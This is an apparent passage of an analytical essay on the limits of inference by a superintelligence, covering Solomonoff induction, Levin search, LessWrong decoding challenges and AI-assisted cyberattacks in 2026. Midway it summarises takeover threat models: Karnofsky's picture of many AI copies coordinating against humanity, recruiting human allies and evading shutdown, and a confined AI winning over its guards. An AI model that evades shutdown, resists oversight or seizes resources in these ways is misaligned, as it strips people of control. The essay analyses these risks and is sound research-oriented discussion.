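A related bound needs no assumption about where the data come from. It uses log loss, under which a predictor loses one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave a quarter. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the method's total loss exceeds any rival's by at most the length of the program that encodes the rival. Someone who knew in advance that a 100-bit hypothesis was correct would therefore have a total loss at most 100 bits lower than that of a Solomonoff reasoner that knew nothing.

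This is strong support for Yudkowsky's view of the theoretical limit, because it bounds the error caused by starting without knowledge, and the bound is small compared with the data in even one photograph. But the theorem limits only the total error, not when the errors happen. With K at 8,000, it allows several thousand bad predictions at the beginning, which would hardly matter over a grid of four million bits but could ruin every prediction about a short message. The theorem also covers only predictions, so it doesn't distinguish between theories of physics that predict the same observations, and the method need not identify the true one.

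### Why no machine can run it

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, says the major drawback of Solomonoff's approach is that it is incomputable. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's prior, M(x), from below by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to determine which programs will never print anything more, so it can't calculate how far the approximation still falls short.

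The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable substitute can have the same guarantee. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose some computable method eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly. We can then build a sequence by running the method at each step and choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 50%. This sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance, which contradicts the assumption.

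Putnam's sequence is contrived, since whoever produces it has to run the predictor to thwart it. The motion of a falling apple doesn't depend on a predictor in this way, so the proof by itself gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to fail at physics. Sterkenburg concludes more generally from the proof that every learning method anyone can run works in some circumstances and fails in others. This agrees with the no-free-lunch theorem and means a real superintelligence would need assumptions that suit its world.

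*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) has a more hopeful result, showing how to predict sequences efficiently if it is feasible to estimate time-bounded description length, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data within a set time. This is a very strong assumption. An efficient estimator that always worked could tell a million encrypted zeros from random noise, because a short, fast program can produce the encrypted zeros. A good cipher is supposed to make telling them apart infeasible.

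### The choice of machine

The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. If only one of two machines has a built-in PNG decoder, a program that prints a PNG picture can be 8,000 bits shorter on that machine. Either machine can run the other's programs through an interpreter, so the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most the length of that interpreter. This difference is a negligible part of the total for a long enough sequence, but it can determine the result for a short one, because 8,000 bits change a hypothesis's starting weight by a factor of 2^8000.

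*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* acknowledges that for any string, however complicated, some machine can print it with a one-bit program. It treats this as a philosophical nuisance that arises only for artificial machines, and recommends using a "natural" machine without extreme biases, though it says nobody has rigorously defined "natural". It also suggests measuring complexity relative to what the reasoner already knows. A reasoner that had stored the PNG standard could refer to it instead of spelling it out.

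Sterkenburg is less reassured, noting that two fixed choices of machine agree on average complexity as a sequence grows, but that for a particular sequence the difference can be arbitrarily large. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that two defences of the method are in tension because computable approximations do not always converge with one another. One defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, and the other is that computers can approximate what they can't compute exactly.

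In practice, choosing a machine means choosing a prior. If geometry is built into the machine, geometric hypotheses are short and so start with a high probability. Anyone who wants a definite number from the formula has to put some knowledge into the machine first, so we can't use the theoretical limit to settle whether a superintelligence could do without prior knowledge.

### Levin search

A bounded agent also needs a way to find good programs. Leonid Levin published a general method in 1973 that works for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. Running programs one at a time would fail as soon as one of them ran forever, so Levin search runs them all in turn and gives longer programs less time. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the steps:

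1. Set a time budget of T steps, starting with T = 2.
2. Run each program p that is short enough to receive a share of the budget for up to T × 2^(−ℓ(p)) steps.
3. Stop if the output of any program passes the check.
4. Otherwise, double T and start again.

The shares in one round add up to no more than T. If the successful program has ℓ bits and needs t steps, including the check, it finishes once T reaches about 2^ℓ × t. The earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the last one, so the whole search takes about 2^ℓ × t steps, up to a small constant factor. The search is called "optimal" because 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so if one fast program solves a whole class of problems, Levin search is slower than that program by a fixed factor on all of them.

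But the factor is about a million for a 20-bit program, a trillion for a 40-bit program and 10^30 for a 100-bit program. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* gives a method that reduces it to about 5 when a program can be proved correct and fast. However, the method has to search through possible proofs, which adds a fixed amount of computation that is exponential in the length of the proof it needs. Levin search also requires a quick way to check answers, which not every problem has. It's easy to verify that a short program reproduces an image file, but no general test can establish that it is the shortest one, let alone that it describes the scene correctly.

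The version of Levin search in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* shows most clearly how much prior knowledge can speed up a search. It gives each program time in proportion to its prior probability, whatever the prior is, so the search time is roughly the right program's running time divided by its prior probability. If learning raises that probability a billionfold, the search becomes a billion times faster.

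Solomonoff proposed getting this benefit by reusing earlier solutions. As Chedid recounts, he argued that machines could not match human problem solving if they started from scratch each time. If a program can refer to routines the system has already found, its description gets shorter and the search time falls exponentially. Suppose a solution combines five routines from a library of 1,000, and each trial takes a million steps. There are about 10^15 combinations, so the search takes about 10^21 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second could finish in under 20 minutes. Writing the same routines out in full might take thousands of bits, too many for any computer to find them by blind search.

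### The computing budget of the universe

In the 2022 discussion, one participant responded to faul_sname's claim that a patient programmer could recognise a three-dimensional scene in a photograph. To test the idea that the photograph showed such a scene, the programmer would need something like a ray tracer, a program that draws a scene by following lines of sight from a viewpoint to the objects they hit. The participant had found a ray tracer that seemed to fit in 64 bytes, and asked how much computing it would take to find it by brute force. They calculated that a search using the whole universe could cover only about 44 bytes of program.

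The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and 100 billion years is about 3.2 × 10^27 nanoseconds. If every atom tested one program per nanosecond for that long, they would test about 3.2 × 10^107 programs. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 357, so the search would cover all programs of up to 357 bits, or 44.6 bytes. The participant's figure is correct. There are about 1.3 × 10^154 programs of 64 bytes, roughly 4 × 10^46 times as many as the search could test.

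The participant's more modest calculation assumed the use of every atom in the Milky Way for 100 years, with a million atom-seconds per program. That would be enough to test all programs only up to about 30 bytes long. A real computer testing 10^18 programs per second, which is a very generous assumption, would not get through all the 11-byte programs in a year.

These numbers slightly overstate the difficulty in one way, because many different 64-byte programs might work as ray tracers. But there would have to be around 10^46 of them for the universe to have enough computation for the search. The numbers also understate the difficulty, because the tiny ray tracer is too crude for a real photograph and the search would also have to find a description of the scene. The participant thought this description would probably be longer than the original picture file. The participant added that humans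 invented ray tracers with much less computation because they had already learned about light from physics and had far more evidence to work with.

The objection rules out brute-force search through raw programs, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's theoretical limit, which assumes unlimited computing power, or his example of fictional physicists, who never search this way.

### A million hypotheses about a grid

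faul_sname replied that nobody needs to search all 64-byte programs. A mathematically minded person could instead write down a million hypotheses about what a two-dimensional grid of numbers might represent. This would be tedious, but the commenter thought it would take extreme patience rather than extreme intelligence. The person would then build a model for each hypothesis and adjust it until it fitted the data as well as possible.

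The commenter's examples start with a flat grid of numbers in three-dimensional space. Each number might represent what the grid cuts through at that point, the distance to the first object along a line perpendicular to the grid, or some other property of that object. The same three interpretations apply if the grid wraps around all or part of a cylinder, sphere or ring. Basic ray tracing needs geometry and linear algebra, but no knowledge of atoms or quantum mechanics.

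Picking one hypothesis from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, compared with 512 for picking out one 64-byte program. If fitting each hypothesis took a trillion steps, fitting the whole list would take 10^18 steps, or about a second on the computer that would need more than a year to search every 11-byte program.

Fitting the models is also easier than it looks. faul_sname imagined describing a photograph of an apple with a red sphere, a green plane for the lawn, a blue plane for the sky and a bright sphere for the sun. If each object takes seven numbers of 10 bits each, the scene takes 280 bits. Trying all 2^280 scenes would be impossible, but moving the red sphere closer to the right position usually improves the fit, so the search can adjust one number at a time. Trying every value of each of the 28 numbers in turn takes fewer than 29,000 trials per pass, although the search might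 need many passes and could get stuck on a poor fit.

The commenter, faul_sname, accepted that the argument would fail if the scene and a table of corrections took more space than an ordinary compressed version of the picture. faul_sname expected the argument to survive but hadn't tested it, and acknowledged that modern lossless photo compression doesn't seem to work by simulating objects in space. That is only weak evidence against the idea, because compression software has to be fast, and saving a few hundred bits isn't worth hours of computation. The scene also doesn't have to explain most of the picture. In a photograph of 921,600 pixels, saving one bit per hundred pixels saves more than 9,000 bits, far more than a simple ray tracer and the scene would take up. A flat drawing of a red circle with some shading would be harder to beat, because it might save nearly as much without any third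 dimension.

faul_sname's reply does concede that a reasoner needs priors. A list of a million hypotheses gives each of them a reasonable chance and almost everything else none, and it is only because of this that the search becomes affordable. The list also reflects human mathematics, which people developed while living in a three-dimensional world. faul_sname admitted to being unable to prove that projections would be among the first million ideas of a mind from somewhere else.

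However, the concession doesn't cover anonymousaisafety's stronger claim that a system would give up once the file matched no format it knew. The list doesn't mention apples, cameras or file formats. It requires only general mathematics, which any superintelligence trained on human writing would have, and a way to tell when a guess is improving. As anonymousaisafety pointed out, the list also assumes that someone has already turned the file into a grid, which may be the hardest part for a compressed picture.

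The argument also depends on the list containing something close to the truth. Neither commenter could calculate how often it would, and both were willing to test this on files whose origin the decoders didn't know.

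## The case that a dangerous system needs no unlimited inference

The dispute between anonymousaisafety and faul_sname was about how much a mind could infer from an unfamiliar file. Someone who fears superintelligence could accept anonymousaisafety's whole position and remain just as worried, because people have robbed banks and won wars without decoding an unknown file format. On this view, intelligence has limits, but they are too far above human ability, or have too little to do with what makes a system dangerous, to keep anyone safe. The writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar argument about the limits that complexity theory sets.

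### What the human examples rely on

Expertium's essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, from 2025, tries to show how strange a mind can look while staying well inside the laws of physics. All five of its examples are human:

- Trevor Rainbolt plays GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a Street View photograph was taken. He has placed a picture of plain blue sky in Indonesia, and recognised Jordan from its pavement.
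- Stephen Wiltshire drew a 19-foot panorama of New York after a 20-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows.
- Magnus Carlsen has played chess blindfolded against ten people.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.

Commenters on Expertium's essay asked what each person had been relying on. Rainbolt's video is a selection of his best guesses, he credits deliberate practice, and dozens of players are better than he is. His task also needs less information than it seems to. Picking one country out of 128 takes seven bits, and even a picture of the sky contains millions of bits, some of which may identify the camera that took it. Rainbolt has seen an enormous number of these pictures and recognises what he has seen before, which is how anonymousaisafety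 expects a superintelligence to work.

Blindfold chess is less of a feat for a grandmaster than for anyone else, since strong players already have to picture positions many moves ahead. Wiltshire's memory is extraordinary, but a camera can do most of what it does. One commenter, who admitted knowing little about the subject, thought American police don't let surrounded hostage-takers trade hostages for an escape. If so, Voss persuaded two dangerous men to do what was best for them, which is probably easier than persuading them to act against their interests.

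Guzmán is the weakest example. His brother Arturo ran the cartel while he was inside, and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. Expertium granted that a confined AI would have no cash, but doubted that this would make a big difference. Another commenter offered a better case in Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who won over his prison guards by talking to them and used them to reach a revolutionary group outside. (He never escaped.)

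The examples are therefore weak evidence about raw intelligence, as several readers complained. But if feats that look magical require only practice, a good memory and the right contacts, a system could perform many of them without extraordinary powers of inference. One reader argued that a person with a single extreme skill changes little, while a system that had all of these skills and could use several at once would be "a completely different game".

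A sceptic asked why anyone should expect one mind to have all these skills, given that no human does. Expertium answered that language models already had at least above-average knowledge of many fields at once. That's a reasonable answer about breadth, but it doesn't address another reader's point that someone with a camera and a chess engine can already match Wiltshire and beat Carlsen, and is no more powerful for it. The skills that matter are the ones that win resources or cooperation from other people, and the essay's only examples of these are Voss and Guzmán.

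### Expertise and the limits of prediction

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala draws on psychologists' research on experts. He agrees with anonymousaisafety that no AI could reach intelligent conclusions by calculating every possibility, but human experts don't do this either. An experienced firefighter recognizes a fire as a familiar type and so knows what to aim for, what to watch and what usually works. Novices typically compare all the options carefully, but they often do badly because they don't know which facts matter.

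Experts who meet something unfamiliar, though, usually simulate it rather than give up. A firefighter who has to lift someone out of an awkward spot, for example, imagines attaching the harness in different places and checks whether each would put a dangerous load on the body. The simulation uses learned knowledge, but it produces an answer that was not already in memory. It falls between lookup and brute-force search, and anonymousaisafety leaves it out when describing the system that concedes defeat.

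Practice builds expertise only where the world is regular enough and gives feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts, who tend to perform badly, face unique cases and may never find out. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, goes further, arguing that accumulating uncertainty limits how intelligent anything can usefully be. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, each tenfold improvement in the precision of measurements extends the forecast by less than a week.

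Sotala accepts that such limits exist and asks how close people are to them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a given date. Its best amateurs, the "superforecasters", outperformed professional analysts who had access to classified data. They were also more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than the other participants were at 100 days.

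The project scored forecasts on a scale where zero is perfect and always answering "50%" earns 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, and in the second year the superforecasters reached 0.07. A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a probability of about 57% would score 0.37, while 65% would earn 0.25 and 81% would earn 0.07. Some of the second-year improvement may be due to easier questions. But most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they can't have outperformed everyone else by considering vastly more possibilities. The ordinary participants' forecasts were evidently much less accurate than the predictability of the events allowed.

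Forecasting better than the superforecasters may be possible too. Sotala cites an estimate that people's mental simulations handle about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is small. He also lists constraints on the human brain, such as the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs, and sees no reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at the limits they set.

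Even among very able people, greater ability is associated with greater achievement. Sotala reports a long-running American study of gifted young people, all from roughly the top 1% in ability. In the top quarter of this group, 32% went on to earn a doctorate and 7.5% a patent, compared with 20% and 3.8% in the bottom quarter. These are correlations, and ambition or schooling may explain part of them. They count against the idea that ability stops mattering once a person is clever enough, but they aren't evidence about what happens beyond the human range.

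Sotala doesn't expect a superintelligence to compute a complete plan for taking over the world. He compares it to a strong player who can't work out a win from the first move but responds to each position better than the opponent does. He also concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible, mainly because he found no way to set a minimum time. That is a weak reason, since failing to find an obstacle to a fast takeover doesn't by itself give grounds to expect one.

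### Many copies of an ordinary mind

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines a system that can do roughly what a human can do when working remotely from a computer, without assuming superhuman ability. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky estimates that once training ends, its owner could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

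To see where a figure like this comes from, suppose training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses 3.2 × 10^21 operations in a year, and the computation used for training could run about 310 million copies for that long. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If training took only 10^26 operations and each copy needed the same amount as before, the number would fall to about 31,000, the size of a large company rather than a rival civilisation. Karnofsky would presumably reply that this is only a starting point, since the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it.

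One of Expertium's readers objected that states and corporations already have potentially unlimited capability. Another replied that an organisation can't duplicate its best employee. A brilliant hire can work at most 16 hours a day, whereas an AI with the same skills could run as a thousand workers at once. Copies would still share their blind spots, so on a problem that defeats the original, a thousand of them would be less useful than a thousand different experts. But they would be enough to get through a large amount of work that one competent person could do.

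Karnofsky agrees that switching off the servers would hinder the AIs, but he expects businesses to have spread them throughout the economy by then, and he thinks a large population of AIs would find human allies and hardware out of reach of a shutdown. He compares the situation to a revolt in which people mostly behave until they see a real chance of winning. He openly assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. His argument is therefore only that such an attempt could succeed, and it doesn't address how likely one is.

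### Does better prediction stop paying?

The original 2022 post suggests the opposite. In its example, an insurer charges $100,000 for a $1,000,000 policy and gains less from each tenfold cut in error than from the one before. Its profit can't exceed the $100,000 premium, however accurate it becomes. The post's author expected the result to carry over to other kinds of bets and suspected that many other cognitive abilities would show similarly diminishing returns.

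A commenter compared this to giving a mathematics undergraduate and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, a quiz from a children's counting book. Both would get full marks, which would wrongly suggest that mathematical skill has sharply diminishing returns. Likewise, at 99% accuracy the insurer has already collected nine-tenths of the most this bet could pay, so the example can't show how much further skill is worth.

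Someone much more capable would look for different bets. The commenter who drew the comparison with chimpanzees pointed out that humans know the mass of the Earth and that there are infinitely many primes, while a chimpanzee has no answer to such questions, not even a slightly wrong one. When a question can be settled by proof, a small gain in ability can take someone from having no idea to being practically certain.

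Many tasks also have thresholds. A Moon mission designed by engineers who are 10% worse doesn't get 90% of the way there. To see what this does to the insurer's curve, suppose a task consists of many steps, every one of which has to succeed, with no chance to correct a mistake:

| Accuracy at each prediction or step | Insurer's expected profit | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 10,000 steps |
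|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0 | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | $90,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | $99,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | $99,900 | 99% | 37% |
| 99.999% | $99,990 | 99.9% | 90% |

Going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth another $900 to the insurer. For the 10,000-step task, it raises the chance of success from almost zero to more than one in three. Returns diminish here too once success is nearly certain, but by then a longer task has become feasible. Real workers check and repair their work, so the actual thresholds are less sharp than these.

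The post made an exception for winner-take-all contests, and that exception covers a lot of what people fear. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet against a rival has almost no advantage in any one bet, but has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000. In a contest, the winner's accuracy also harms the loser. Suppose ten of an insurer's 100 customers are going to claim, and a competitor who knows which ten offers the other 90 a slightly lower price. The competitor makes nearly $9 million, and the first insurer, left with the ten, loses $9 million.

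How quickly returns fall in general depends on which tasks remain undone and who else is competing for them, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that.

### Known methods at a lower price

Events in 2026 tested the third position in one field, computer security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and that attacks on systems without the latest security fixes would increase.

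In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen significantly since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the attacks had put some services out of action and breached some systems. The attackers used known vulnerabilities and common tools, but they could work faster and more persistently, at low cost. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, had warned earlier that month of an unprecedented rise in incidents. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, he says that this is "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a new scale.

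The size of the rise is harder to establish. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported far more breaches in October, and many of those put the increase at 30% to 100%. But the article also reports that Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous October, and that Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no increase in severe ones. Most of these firms sell help to victims, and their counts don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. The safest reading is that cheap attacks became much more common, but the most severe attacks may not have.

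Even so, the pattern resembles Karnofsky's argument on a small scale. In Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, an executive at Google's security company Mandiant says that a team of a few people can now reach hundreds of organisations. Labour had been the scarce resource, and AI supplied it. Defenders can use AI too, but not as freely. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, says that an organisation has to make sure an automated defence won't break its own systems, a problem attackers don't have. Two sides with equally capable models may therefore not be evenly matched.

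Other evidence from the same months suggests that the models can do more than repeat what is known. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong protections and, unlike in an earlier test, no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the NCSC cautioned that the test was not evidence that a model could get past a capable security team. The models may well have combined familiar techniques to get in, but a system that gave up when no known pattern fitted would probably have failed.

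People were behind the attacks of autumn 2026, so the attacks are evidence of what it takes to do harm, but little evidence of what an AI would do on its own. They also fell far short of threatening a civilisation. They mostly exploited old weaknesses, so organisations could have protected themselves by applying existing measures in time.

### Which threats survive if the sceptics are right

If anonymousaisafety is right that a capable system works from learned knowledge and fails where that knowledge runs out, such a system could still attack badly maintained computers, and could carry out fraud and persuasion on a large scale, because people have documented these activities at length. Sotala points out that a system can learn a great deal from such records without interacting with anyone. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then looking it up, and an AI could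 use recorded conversations in the same way. He thinks software security and mathematics can also be studied from existing material, whereas physics would probably need new experiments.

Limits on inference would rule out several more exotic scenarios. A confined AI could not reconstruct the physics and psychology of its captors from very little data, as the people in *That Alien Message* do. It also could not break sound encryption by thinking harder, work out a flawless plan for conquest in advance, or design nanotechnology by thought alone. If those were the only routes to disaster, "intelligence is not magic" would be a good reason to relax.

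Scenarios that depend on original research, such as an AI that designs a better AI or a new weapon, remain plausible to the extent that new results come from recombining existing knowledge, or that the system can run experiments. If the sceptics are right that a system can't infer what it hasn't seen, denying it data and laboratory access would be a useful precaution against these scenarios.

Karnofsky's scenario needs no new science, so limits on inference barely weaken it. Whether it could happen depends on how many copies of the AI the available hardware can run, whether the copies would act together against people, and whether anyone could shut them down in time.

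## Tests with undeciphered messages

The easiest part of the dispute to test is how far a mind can get with unfamiliar data. Someone makes a file, keeps its origin secret and sees what other people can work out. LessWrong members tried this in 2022, and an astronomer and a group of artists ran larger versions with simulated messages from space. In 2026, AI models began to solve ciphers that people had failed to solve for centuries.

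### A list of numbers from a short program

In mid-2022, a LessWrong member posted a binary file that was supposed to be a message from aliens, to find out whether bounded agents had any chance of doing what the physicists do in Yudkowsky's story. Readers could work together and had two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file, preferably with a short program, but they finished in two days.

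One early clue was that each bit matched the bit before it 55% of the time but the bit 64 places earlier 68% of the time, which suggested that the file consisted of eight-byte blocks. Another was that the last byte of each block took only the values 63, 64, 191 and 192. A participant called gjm read each block as a double-precision floating-point number, the format most computers use for numbers with a fractional part. This gave 2,095 numbers, all between −4 and 4.2. The last byte varied so little because, in this format, it holds the sign and rough size of the number.

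The list starts 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05, 0.675. Participants noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one and that others came in pairs, such as −1.15 and 1.15. Another participant, harfe, tried out formulas until the whole rule emerged. The program reads through the list from the beginning while adding new numbers to the end. At each step it takes the next two numbers, x and y:

1. If either is greater than 2 or less than −2, the program adds x/2 to the list and moves forward one place.
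2. Otherwise, it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves forward two places.

The first three numbers are given, and the first five steps produce the next eleven:

| x | y | Numbers added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| 2.1 | −0.5 | 1.05 |
| −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.675, −1.15, 1.15 |
| 1.05 | 0.675 | 1.70875, 0.375, −0.375 |
| −1.15 | 1.15 | −0.3225, −2.3, 2.3 |

harfe's program was a few hundred characters long and reproduced all 16,760 bytes exactly. A standard zip program could only shrink the file to about 10,000 bytes.

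Identifying the number format was probably the most important step in the solution. Each new number depends on at most two earlier ones, so a solver can check a guess about one number without understanding the rest. Testing 1,000 simple formulas on every pair of neighbouring numbers that comes before each entry would require about 2.2 billion tests, which a laptop could run in about a minute. Nearly all of these tests would fail if the solver used the wrong number format.

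anonymousaisafety was disappointed by the encoding, having excluded such standard formats from the argument that unknown files are hard to decode. The organiser came to regret it too, and thought the file was also too easy because it recorded every number the process produced, whereas real measurements capture a small part of a larger system. Prior knowledge had not always helped, though. The organiser suspected that the story about aliens had led many people to reject the floating-point idea despite the evidence for it.

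Solvers did much worse on a follow-up, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. The generating program was about as short as the first one and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and arrays, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author said they would be shocked if anyone solved it, and nobody had posted a solution in the thread by May 2024. Rewriting the program in a faster language might cut the running time to six seconds, but one processor core would still need about 70 days to test a million candidates, unless wrong ones could be ruled out early. The failure is hard to interpret, because the author feared that the first contest had used up people's effort and interest. But it is also what one would expect, because Levin search takes longer to find programs that run slowly.

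### A photograph of bismuth

anonymousaisafety built a harder file to test some specific predictions by faul_sname. These concerned any file of more than a million bytes that gzip, a common compression program, could shrink to less than half its size, but that no existing tool could shrink to less than a tenth. Given time, faul_sname expected to write a decompressor that took up less space, together with its compressed data, than the gzipped file. The decompressor would also contain a lot of legible information about the structure of the data. In a contest with a large prize, faul_sname thought, the winning programs would model the scene that the sensors had recorded and then correct the errors.

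In the cover story, astronomers had picked up a routine alien transmission of 16,800,688 bits, and an intern had packed it into 2,100,086 bytes. anonymousaisafety supplied the intern's code but no information about the contents.

The most successful solver, Mateon1, had not read the original argument. After undoing the intern's packing, Mateon1 suspected that the bits came in groups of seven, and loaded the groups into an image editor as shades of grey. At a width of 4,000 they looked like a very noisy picture. Keeping every fourth group gave four pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Three were mostly noise, but the other was recognisably a crystal of bismuth, a metal that forms colourful stepped shapes. The work took about an hour and a half.

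Mateon1 still misunderstood the format at this point, and thought that one bit in each group was a plus or minus sign. But the picture showed traces of the repeating colour pattern found in camera sensors. Mateon1 wrote a program to fill in the missing colours, put the result through a reverse image search and found a stock photograph. Counting which groups tended to follow each other later revealed that the supposed sign was a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s in a group even so that a receiver can detect errors. The full layout accounts for every bit in the transmission:

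| Part of the transmission | Bits |
|---|---|
| Opening, probably to synchronise the receiver | 78 |
| 37 groups of seven with odd parity | 259 |
| Header of 50 groups with even parity | 350 |
| 600,000 pixels of four groups each | 16,800,000 |
| Leftover zero | 1 |

Mateon1 also worked out how the noise was made. anonymousaisafety had multiplied each brightness value from 0 to 255 by 65,793, which spreads the values over the whole 24-bit range, and then added a random whole number from 0 to 1,676.

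All this knowledge did surprisingly little for compression:

| Method | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| No compression | 2,100,086 |
| zpaq, a general-purpose compressor, on the original file | 846,149 |
| cmix, a stronger general-purpose compressor, on the original file | 760,584 |
| Best general-purpose method after rearranging the data | 713,248 |
| Purpose-built method, leaving out the headers | 712,439 |

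Knowing the structure saved about 6% compared with running cmix on the original. The saving is this small partly because the noise takes up 465,255 bytes however well the solver understands the picture, unless the solver can predict the random number generator. Excluding those bytes, the saving would be about 16%.

faul_sname, working separately, also identified the picture, but got less far with the format. After reading Mateon1's solution, faul_sname withdrew the prediction that they could probably beat the best general-purpose compressors on this file in a reasonable time. The picture was blurry, an earlier conversion to JPEG had destroyed some of its detail, and the data that looked random really were random. anonymousaisafety accepted that a solver could beat gzip, but doubted that the result matched what faul_sname had described. Mateon1's method captured the file format and contained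 no model of a crystal or of light falling on it. Mateon1 thought that such a model might pay for itself with dozens of photographs from different angles, but not with one.

The decoding result counted against the sceptical side. anonymousaisafety had expected that solvers would have to work out the transmission format before they could see anything, and admitted making "a crucial mistake". The picture had appeared while the solver was using the wrong number of bits per value and discarding most of the data. Under the counting argument, each wrong layout is a wasted trial, but here a wrong layout revealed the answer.

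However, anonymousaisafety had argued about a different file. They had also built a stream of mock telemetry from many sensors, with 6-, 12-, 24- and 36-bit integers and unusual fractional formats. They replaced it with a picture because anything else of that size seemed impossible to decode, so nobody found out whether the telemetry could be decoded.

### Messages that strangers are meant to read

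A sender who wants to be understood can make decoding much easier. *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes a test of this, the SETI Decrypt Challenge. In April 2016, the astrophysicist René Heller posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook, along with six questions about the imaginary senders.

The number of digits is a clue because it is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, so only six widths divide it evenly, not counting a single row or column. A width of 359 gives seven pages of 757 rows each. The first page is a frame, the second counts upwards from zero in binary and the third lists prime numbers. The other four are pictures, with numbers above them that give a length and a time.

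The lengths are multiples of an unfamiliar unit, about 2.5 times the Planck length, which physicists derive from constants of nature. Solvers could convert the lengths to metres without identifying the unit, because the fourth page gives the wavelength of the signal as about 1.6368 × 10^34 units and Heller had stated the radio frequency, which corresponds to a wavelength of 66.3 centimetres. The alien on the fifth page is 6.048 × 10^34 units tall, which is 3.695 wavelengths, or 2.45 metres.

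The first correct answers arrived the next day. By early June, Heller had received 66 correct submissions from 71 people, including two school students. In the forum thread *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, one solver said that the challenge had taken a few hours and that practice with binary numbers had helped.

Only about half of the solutions were fully independent. Someone posted a spoiler on Reddit on 7 May, and most of the answers after that were correct. Heller also gave hints, including the three prime factors and that the message was a black-and-white image. Solvers knew what to look for from the six questions, and Heller concedes that without them people might not have matched the numbers to the right properties. In Heller's view, a truly blind test is impossible on Earth because sender and receiver share so much education.

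Daniela de Paulis led *A Sign in Space*, an art project meant to remove some of that common ground. A European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted the project's message in May 2023. The 4.8-gigabyte recording mixed the message with the spacecraft's ordinary data, according to Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* Volunteers knew when the message would arrive. They compared the recording with earlier transmissions, found an unusually large data packet, and filtered it down to an 8.2-kilobyte image of white dots in five clusters.

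The European Space Agency (ESA) says that an online community of 5,000 people extracted this image within 10 days. Decoding it took another year. Volunteers suggested star maps, Morse code and molecules, and one software engineer's best guess was a number system that counted from one to five. After running simulations for days, Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli found that the dots could be turned into a diagram of five amino acids. They sent de Paulis the answer in June 2024.

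The diagram's meaning remains open, as de Paulis intended. Another volunteer, an astrophysics student, told Scientific American that decoders start to see patterns and have to ask whether they are "just projecting". Projection was a serious risk because the message was only 8.2 kilobytes and people could try any transformation they liked. The message was also harder than Heller's, even though it was far shorter and its makers wanted people to solve it, so a sender's good intentions don't always make a message easy to solve.

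### Finding the shape of a message automatically

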